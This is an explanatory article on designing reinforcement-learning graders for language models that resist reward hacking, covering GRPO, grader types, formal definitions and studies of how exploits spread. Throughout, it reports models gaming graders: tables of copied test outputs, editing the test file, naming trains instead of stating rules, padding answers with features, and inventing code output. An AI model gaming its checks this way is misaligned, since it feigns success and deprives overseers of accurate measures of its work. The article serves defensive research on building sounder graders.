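# Designing reinforcement-learning graders that resist reward hacking

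## What a grader does and how a model comes to game it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results.

The number comes from a grader, which may be a short program, a second language model with marking instructions, or both. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. A rollout is a single sampled attempt, including everything the policy wrote and did along the way. The intended objective is what the designer actually wants, such as code that works or medical advice a physician would endorse. The grader only approximates that objective, but its number is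 the only information about an answer's quality that training uses. If a behaviour earns a high number without serving the objective, training will tend to make it more common.

### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers training the company's models, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. The platform takes a prompt from the developer's dataset and has the model answer it several times. The grader scores each answer. The platform then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the cycle with other prompts. The model must succeed some of the time at the start, because if it never solves a task, there is nothing to reinforce.

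*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each question. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run produced more than five million rollouts, so a trick that turns up once in ten thousand attempts would appear about five hundred times, and the grader might reward it each time.

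DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts of one prompt with one another. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe it as a cornerstone of reasoning training. Each rollout receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. The update makes a rollout more likely if it scored above its group's average (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scored below (a negative advantage).

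Suppose a programming prompt has tests that the policy can read, and the policy produces a group of four rollouts. One solves the problem, one contains only a table of the outputs that the tests expect, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the table of copied outputs as strongly as the real solution. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout, so the calculation doesn't identify which part of an answer deserved the reward.

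*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Computing it with a divisor of one less than the group size would change the advantages above to roughly ±0.87. A small floor under the denominator prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

If all four rollouts pass, or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing about that prompt. Adding ten points to every reward would change nothing either, because the policy learns only from differences in reward within a group. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes a team that ran into this problem while training a model to ask clarifying questions before writing code. The reward added up several components and gave the heaviest weight to whether the code worked, but a fault made that component return the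 same value on every rollout. The rate of clarifying questions climbed from about 34% to 96%, while the correctness of the code barely moved and the overall training curves looked healthy throughout.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. With pass-or-fail rewards and a group of 16, a passing answer earns an advantage of 1 if half the group passes and about 3.9 if it is the only one that passes. The larger advantage is useful when the lone pass is a breakthrough on a hard problem, but it reinforces a trick just as strongly the first time one appears.

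### Kinds of grader

OpenAI's companion guide, *Graders*, lists the common types. The simplest is a string check, which compares text and returns 1 or 0. If the reference answer is "Paris", "Paris" scores 1 and "Lyon" scores 0. One variant returns 1 whenever the answer contains the reference, so a list of forty capitals that includes Paris would also pass. Exact matching can reject correct answers. In OpenAI's example, a model answers 1 where the reference is 1.0 and gets no credit.

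A text-similarity grader scores how closely an answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1. A misspelt name, such as "Jon Doe" for "John Doe", loses a little credit instead of all of it. For longer answers, these graders can use standard measures of how many words and phrases the two texts share.

A grader that runs code can check things that comparing strings cannot. DeepSeek graded programming answers by running them against a fixed set of test cases. In the coding task above, AWS meant the reward to be the fraction of hidden unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's results) that the final code passed, so passing seven out of ten tests would give a reward of 0.7.

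When no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, developers prompt a language model to do the grading, which is called a model grader or LLM judge. OpenAI's worked example uses one to grade answers about a fictional company's security policy. The policy mentions encryption for stored data but doesn't mention data in transit. When the question is whether data in transit is encrypted, the grader gives 1.0 to an answer that calls for a review and 0.5 to a confident yes, because the policy doesn't support that assumption. The developer writes these score levels into the grader's prompt, with sample answers for each.

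The reward model, a precursor of the model grader, is a network trained specifically to predict a preference or a quality score. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them for general helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because it had seen that longer exposure could also lead to reward hacking.

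A reward can also combine scores from several graders. In OpenAI's example, the model must extract a person's name and email address. A similarity grader scores the name, a string check scores the email, and the reward is (name + email) / 2, so an answer with the wrong email can earn at most 0.5. DeepSeek's reward rule for R1-Zero also added two scores with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format.

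### What counts as reward hacking

The problem is older than language models. A well-known early case is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish a true reward, which corresponds to the intended objective, from a proxy reward, which corresponds to the grader. Write J for the average reward a policy collects. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

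J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement to anyone reading the grader's score and is in fact a step back.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is incomplete but still unhackable, because no change in which rooms get cleaned can raise the proxy's score while lowering the true one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0 points), although the owner would rather have the two rooms done.

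This standard is very strict, because one bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never come near either of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main results. On a sufficiently large set of policies, a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is always hackable. On a finite set, a usable unhackable proxy exists, under a condition in the corrected version of the theorem. A language model is much closer to the first case, because it samples its answers with probabilities that training can adjust almost continuously. So for practical purposes every grader is hackable in this sense, and a designer can only affect how readily training finds the weakness and how much reward exploiting it yields. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open how safe a hackable proxy might be under limited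 optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must track the true reward reasonably well for that policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. For someone training a language model, it is enough to define reward hacking as raising the grader's score while the intended objective stays flat or falls. An exploit is a particular behaviour that earns undeserved reward, such as the table of copied test outputs. Neither term implies that the model meant to cheat.

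Overfitting can look like reward hacking. An overfitted policy has learned its training prompts too specifically and does worse on new ones. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* describes the usual symptom as a rising training reward with a declining reward on held-out validation prompts. Reward hacking may not produce this pattern, because if the same flawed grader scores both sets of prompts, an exploit that works on one will usually work on the other, and both rewards will rise. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* treats a wide gap between the two rewards as a possible sign of hacking. This is reasonable for exploits that depend on particular training prompts, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence that the policy isn't hacking. OpenAI's test, which checks whether a policy scores well with the grader but badly with human experts, is better suited to detecting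 hacking.

An honest mistake is a failed attempt at the real task, so a working grader marks it down and training makes it rarer. A lucky guess earns undeserved reward, but unreliably. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets full marks a quarter of the time, and a correct guess does not help the model answer the next question. OpenAI treats this as noise in the training signal and recommends making tasks "guess-proof", for instance by asking for an open-ended answer. An exploit earns undeserved reward repeatedly, which is why systematic grading errors are generally more dangerous than random ones.

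### OpenAI's advice and the three design ideas

OpenAI's grader guide ends with design tips. Developers should produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that shifts gradually as answers improve helps training find the changes that matter. They should guard against reward hacking, though the guide offers hardly any method for doing so. They should also start small, experiment and keep revising the grader. For revising model graders, the guide recommends collecting answers of known quality, checking that the grader ranks them as human experts do, and adding awkward cases as they are found. OpenAI had seen the need for revision in practice when a model learned to exploit an early version of the medical grader in its *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

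Three design ideas follow from this advice. The first is to use continuous scores instead of pass or fail. The second is to score several criteria of quality separately and combine them in a weighted total, as the name-and-email grader does on a small scale. The third is to repair the grader in cycles, in which developers train the policy, read the logs of its highest-scoring rollouts, add rules that detect the exploits they find, and train again.

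OpenAI is phasing out the platform for which it wrote the guide. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Other providers still give similar advice. Microsoft (2026), in guidance for its own fine-tuning service, tells developers to use "well-distributed rewards", start small and change one thing at a time, though it prefers fixed checks to model graders wherever they suffice. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends starting with 100 to 200 examples and adjusting the reward function if rewards stop improving.

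Much of this guidance doesn't distinguish between helping the model learn and making the grader harder to game. OpenAI justifies a smooth score by its effect on learning. Microsoft, however, lists partial credit across several dimensions among its remedies for reward hacking, and AWS recommends combining several signals partly because it considers single scalar rewards "straightforward to game". The two kinds of claim need different evidence. To test whether a design helps learning, one can compare how quickly performance on the intended objective rises under each design. Testing whether it resists gaming requires an estimate of how much of the reward is undeserved, based on a measure independent of the grader, such as marking by experts. The answers are likely to differ, because a score that separates more rollouts gives the policy more to learn from, and the advantage formula works the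 same way whether those rollouts differ in quality or in how well they exploit the grader.

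## Which grading errors a model learns to exploit

A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to how easily a policy can game it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, in no pattern that the policy could use, and the model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from about 5% to 72%, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", which the policy could easily learn to write, and accuracy on an arithmetic task ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

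### Kinds of grading error

A grader can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which rewards a bad answer, and a false rejection, which withholds reward from a good one. (Papers usually call the grader a verifier and the errors false positives and false negatives.) Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting good answers. Gupta and Joshi cite *TinyV* (2025), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct and had often been rejected for an unexpected format or notation. Unit tests mostly err by accepting bad answers, because a handful of tests can't cover every input. Model graders also tend to accept too much, and some approve an answer that is just a single colon.

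*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors from systematic ones. A random error reverses the verdict by chance, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer, such as its format or a keyword, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

In theory, the effect of random grading errors depends on Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and correct answers earn 0.6 more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO in which training with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but more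 slowly. When J is zero, the policy doesn't learn, and when J is negative, it gets worse. The paper's programming experiments with artificial noise showed the same boundary at zero. But the analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, so it doesn't cover exploits, which are wrong answers that are much more likely to be accepted than the rest.

### How a rare exploit grows

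Suppose that on a hard prompt the policy finds the correct answer 0.1% of the time, produces an exploit 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. With 16 rollouts per group, about 15% of groups contain the exploit, usually as the only passing rollout, which gives it an advantage of about 3.9. The update makes the exploit more likely, so it appears in more groups and training reinforces it more often. The exploit is already common by the time accepted answers fill enough of the group to shrink its advantage.

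The table below shows this process, assuming for simplicity that each round of training doubles the odds of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one. The easy prompt has the same exploit at the same starting frequency, but the policy already solves that prompt 30% of the time.

| Rounds of training | Hard prompt: correct | Hard prompt: exploit | Easy prompt: correct | Easy prompt: exploit |
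|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 23.9% | 90.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 83.6% | 96.6% | 3.2% |

On the hard prompt, the average reward climbs from about 1% to 92%, and most of it is for wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the grader accepts rises from 1% to 91%, even though the grader stays the same. A false-acceptance rate measured before training applies only to the answers the policy was giving at the time. Egashira and colleagues saw this in practice with a grader that accepted near misses on arithmetic problems. Its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

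This growth can't start until the policy samples the exploit. In Rad and colleagues' model, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so almost any exploit could appear, but the run may end before the policy samples it.

The quality of the answers that trigger a grading error matters as well as their frequency. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with many different trigger phrases, each of which made the grader accept any answer containing it. They recorded how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with poor answers, and usually made accuracy level off early if they went with good ones, since the policy could collect full reward without improving further. Rare phrases that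 went with poor answers mostly died out. This explains the damage done by "python". A policy rewarded for that word began to write code and invent the output, whereas a policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its normal working with the word.

They also found a case where the grader with fewer errors did more harm. One grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side. Another accepted them only on one side, either above or below the true value. The one-sided grader made fewer false acceptances at the start, but the final results were worse, apparently because it pushed the policy consistently in one direction.

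### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the table, correct answers become more common even on the hard prompt. For correctness to fall while reward rises, exploits have to displace correct answers as well as failures. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of all answers that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). It falls during training whenever

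p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as exploits make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while exploits rise from 20% to 40% of accepted answers, correct answers fall from 40% to 36% of all answers.

Moya and colleagues trace growth in exploits' share of the accepted answers to two effects. In the first, which they call hack bias, exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a large share tends to grow. The second, leakage, depends on what exploits and correct answers have in common. Suppose correct answers are longer than rejected ones and exploits are longer still. An update that favours length, because longer answers are accepted more often, will then favour exploits most. Leakage can also shrink the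 exploits' share.

In simulations of a simple one-step task, the outcome depended heavily on what share of accepted answers were exploits at the start. When the share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose at first and fell later, so an early check would have missed the decline.

They also proved that the training record alone is not enough to detect the problem. A log of prompts, answers and grader verdicts looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are exploits, because the true labels never affect it. Without other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, an algorithm that has only this log cannot detect exploits, or guarantee that it will reduce them without also reducing correct answers. A person who understands the task has that knowledge, so the result is not a reason to avoid reading the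 traces.

Their own remedy uses audits that show whether particular accepted answers are correct. The method calculates the change to the model's weights that would make the audited exploits less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so the probability taken from exploits goes to correct answers.

To test the correction, the researchers trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This is a strong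 result for such limited auditing, but the setting was favourable because the exploit had one obvious form and the audits were always right. The researchers also taught the model the exploit beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how likely a policy is to discover one.

### Lenient and strict graders compared

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could calculate the true reward of every rollout. The policy has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so they could compute every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. Their exact grader, called a process oracle because it scores the reasons as well as the decision, penalizes explanations for both missing and irrelevant features.

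They then made seven faulty versions of this grader and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each, while the exact grader scored the same rollouts in the background. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
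| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the named features are enough to fix the decision, and ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Rewards relevant features without penalising irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise | Randomly misreads which features the answer names | 0.821 at 5% noise; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
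| Coarse taxonomy | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model grader | Relies on a language model to identify the named features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader produced the clearest hacking. The policy learned to name nearly every feature, in one case eight when only three determined the decision. In the first run, the grader gave its explanations a score of 0.940, but their true score was 0.667. With the outcome-only grader, almost every rollout stated the right decision, so rewards within a group were usually equal and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal. The stale grader scored explanations about 0.3 too low but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked them almost correctly and the training method used only reward differences within a group.

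A measure of ranking mistakes therefore predicted the damage better than the size of the scoring error did. Arunkumar and colleagues define this measure, selection error, as the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half a mistake. They multiplied it by the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differed, then compared the product with how much lower the true score was than after training on the exact grader. This loss rose with the product 2.3 times as steeply for graders that scored too generously on average as for graders that scored too harshly.

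The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3. On a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and the sufficiency grader did much less damage than before. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Four of the seven runs with harsh graders used random noise and none of the runs with generous graders did, so part of the difference between harsh and generous graders may be due to the difference between random and systematic errors.

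### Does training tolerate errors or amplify them?

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts in the literature. In one, reinforcement learning still works with a faulty grader, and any hacking was already present in the original model. In the other, training makes hacking much more common.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide evidence that training can tolerate some random grading errors. They trained models on short programming problems and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results in a group. Reversing every reward reverses every advantage, so at 20% noise the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal value and keeps the correct sign. Performance at that noise level stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly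 three points. The noise was redrawn at random each time a prompt came up, so the result doesn't extend to a grader that makes the same mistakes every time. When they replaced the tests with a small model as the grader, the scores it gave kept rising while the policy's results on real tests declined.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) makes a stronger case for tolerance because the errors were systematic and came from tests that people use. Zhang trained the same small model on 250 Python tasks twice, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about a hundred generated tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. False acceptances did not become more common over 400 steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. These programs looked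 like genuine attempts that happened to pass, and they shared no common trick.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives the policy an arithmetic puzzle and lets it edit the file that tests its solution. Gupta and Joshi report that most models trained in this environment did not adopt the exploit, but that hacking reached 80–90% of rollouts at its peak.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler exploit. Its tasks describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again, because a real rule would still work but a list of names would fail. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave answers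 that failed this second check on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the larger GPT-5 did so on 4. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Models without this kind of training never used the shortcut.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, because comparing finished models can't establish that training caused the behaviour. With the original grader, the reward began to diverge from the score on renamed trains at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With a grader that applied the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

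Li and colleagues suggest that the two accounts may describe different kinds of exploit. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects its answers to others. If a wrong answer passes on one prompt and fails on the rest, the failures make it less likely on every prompt, whereas passing on most prompts makes it more likely.

One experiment tested whether a model is more likely to learn a grading error that many problems share. It used 64 multiplication problems and a tiny network whose answer probabilities could be calculated exactly. The grader always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but when all 64 shared one, the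 average was 16%, with wide variation between runs. The contrast was much larger under GRPO, where the percentage fell by about 10 points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a single shared one. The effect disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the network. Sharing was not the only factor, because larger training steps could amplify even an unshared error.

This would fit the earlier results, since Zhang's weak tests let through different wrong programs on different tasks, while editing the test file works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. But nobody has measured how widely exploits are shared in those experiments, and Zhang found that errors persisted, whereas the theory would predict a decline. For now it is a plausible hypothesis from a very small model. If it holds, it affects which grader errors are most worth fixing. Li and colleagues compared two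 fixes that removed the same number of false acceptances. Fixing the shared wrong answer gave accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the scattered ones at the standard step size, and 38 points higher at a larger one.

### Should a grader err towards strictness?

Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers to prefer a pessimistic grader if they have to choose. There is a good case for this when the likely errors are systematic. Egashira and colleagues trained two models with a grader that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Training was slow but still succeeded. One model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to fool the language detector, so false rejections can also teach a model odd habits.

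The evidence is mixed on whether random false acceptances or random false rejections do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment in which false acceptances did somewhat more harm, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite a school mathematics experiment with the opposite result.

Rejecting correct answers does the most harm on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 56% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. If the grader rejects half of those correct answers, only 33% of groups contain an accepted one. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the same rejection rate barely changes the share of groups with an accepted answer. Real graders can make this worse, because their false rejections may cluster on hard problems. One model grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6%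 in the easiest. In *TinyV*, repairing false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

It makes sense, then, to be strict about particular loopholes that the policy can reach, especially ones that work on many prompts, rather than make the whole grader stricter. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such loopholes before training by fuzzing the grader, or feeding it many odd answers. Making the grader stricter overall may help little. Zhang's much larger test suite hardly improved the trained model, and an audit could confirm that only about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed it were wrong.

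Another option is to keep the grader but rely more on its rejections than its acceptances during training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied graders whose rejections were almost always right but whose acceptances were wrong 20–78% of the time. Its method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. It skips groups with no accepted answers, because they give no sign of a better answer to move towards. Across five benchmarks, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct averaged 52.9%, against 48.9% with GRPO, and a larger model showed a similar gain. The method depends on trustworthy rejections, so it would suit a lenient grader better than a strict one that rejects some correct answers.

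## Why continuous scores help a model learn

The usual argument for continuous scores has four premises. The policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. Binary scores often produce such groups. Partial credit gives better attempts higher scores than worse ones, so learning can continue. If honest attempts earn reward, training is less likely to settle on an exploit. Only the last premise concerns reward hacking, and the first three could all be true of a grader that the policy later exploits.

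### How often binary scores tie

When every rollout in a group gets the same score, GRPO's advantages are all zero. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the same is true of any method that takes its baseline from the group's scores.

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and each rollout is independent. In a group of G rollouts, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

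p^G + (1 − p)^G

*Where Groups Split* (2026) proves that this holds for GRPO with or without dividing by the standard deviation. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time produces as many ties as one it solves 5% of the time.

| Solve rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
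| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Larger groups reduce ties, but generating rollouts is usually the most expensive part of training, and doubling the group doubles that cost.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and a whole dataset usually produces more tied groups than you would calculate from its average solve rate. If the policy always solves a fifth of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is 20% but every group is a tie. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using groups of ten attempts. Under a binary reward, 60–70% of the groups typically tied.

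Ties can also make a working run look broken. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a larger model on competition mathematics, where about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the other steps had an average reward of 0.48. By contrast, in an earlier run where the task was too hard, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma recommends logging the share of tied groups from the start, because the average reward doesn't reveal it.

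*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This is consistent with the argument that tied scores hinder learning, but weaker models fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation can't show how much the ties themselves reduced performance.

Continuous scores are only one way to handle ties. DAPO discards tied groups and draws new prompts to replace them, but only after it has spent compute generating their rollouts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which still learns from tied groups by basing the advantages on the policy's uncertainty at each token. The first premise is therefore true of plain GRPO but not of every training method.

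### Reward variance and learning speed

A tie is the extreme case of a grader giving answers similar rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case using reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. For a binary score, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, so it is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%.

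They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

if everything else stays the same. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the grader's score. It doesn't promise that high variance will make learning fast, and the proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

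In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used a separate, high-quality one as a stand-in for the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores. The policy improved more slowly with that reward model than with others that ranked only 59–66% of the pairs correctly.

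The less accurate graders eventually lost their lead, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall through reward hacking. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Higher variance speeds up the learning of whatever the grader rewards, including outputs it scores wrongly.

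A continuous score can have less variance than a binary one. At a solve rate of 50%, a binary score has the highest variance possible for any score between 0 and 1, while a model grader that gives almost every answer 0.6 or 0.7 has very little. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which scales up small differences. Under GRPO, most of the benefit of a continuous score should therefore come from having fewer ties, but this scaling also magnifies meaningless differences, as the next section explains.

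### Ways to build partial credit

For code, the simplest continuous score is the fraction of tests passed. Suppose four rollouts pass 9, 6, 2 and 0 tests out of 10. Under a binary score, all four fail, so the policy learns nothing from them. With the pass rate as the reward, the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.36, +0.50, −0.64 and −1.22. The update favours the two best attempts, although neither passes every test.

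For answers that consist of a set of items, a common choice is the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of the listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the answer lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is which planets in the solar system have rings. The correct answer is Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. An answer of "Saturn, Uranus, Mars" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.57. "Saturn" alone has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/4, and scores 0.40. Listing all eight planets has a precision of 1/2 and perfect recall, which gives 0.67. F1 is harder to game than recall alone, which would give the full list a perfect score, but here it still ranks that list above an honest attempt.

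A similar measure, intersection over union, works for locating an object in a picture. It divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3. Verma considers this one of the safer kinds of partial credit, because a high overlap is essentially the goal.

For free text, a developer can write fixed score levels, called anchored levels, into a model grader's prompt, as in the earlier example about a company's security policy. In a more general sample prompt from OpenAI, an answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the reference, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise.

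Even one extra score level can remove most ties. The chance that all G answers in a group get the same score is the sum of each level's probability raised to the power G. If 2% of answers to a hard prompt earn full marks and the rest get zero, 72% of groups of 16 are ties. If another 18% earn half marks instead of zero, the figure falls to about 3%. A few levels can therefore be enough to keep the policy learning, provided the answers that get half marks are better than those that get zero.

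### Whether partial credit leads to correct answers

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward with a pass-rate reward, the fraction of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. In the main setting, the pass-rate reward gave a clear early lead under GRPO, but the lead shrank as training went on. Across four combinations of model and training method, the final success rate on new problems with the pass-rate reward ranged from 2.2 percentage points below the binary result to 0.3 points above it. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four combinations.

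To find out why, they took 392 problems on which every rollout in the group had failed at least one test. Partial credit should help most on these problems, because a binary reward would produce no update. They applied one small update based on the pass rates and found that it hardly changed the likelihood of a known correct solution.

The pass rate often ranked failed attempts badly. In one problem, the program had to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the cells together and divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time, and it outscored an attempt that needed only a small repair. The researchers had a language model sort the failed attempts into near misses and dead ends. On 116 of the 318 problems that had both kinds, the best dead end passed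 more tests than the best near miss.

Wang and colleagues identify another weakness of the pass rate: most tests are easy. For 53% of their training problems, the model already passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time. A rollout can therefore beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests without getting any closer to a full solution. In their experiments, the plain pass rate did worse than a binary reward on three of five benchmarks, even though it produced far fewer ties.

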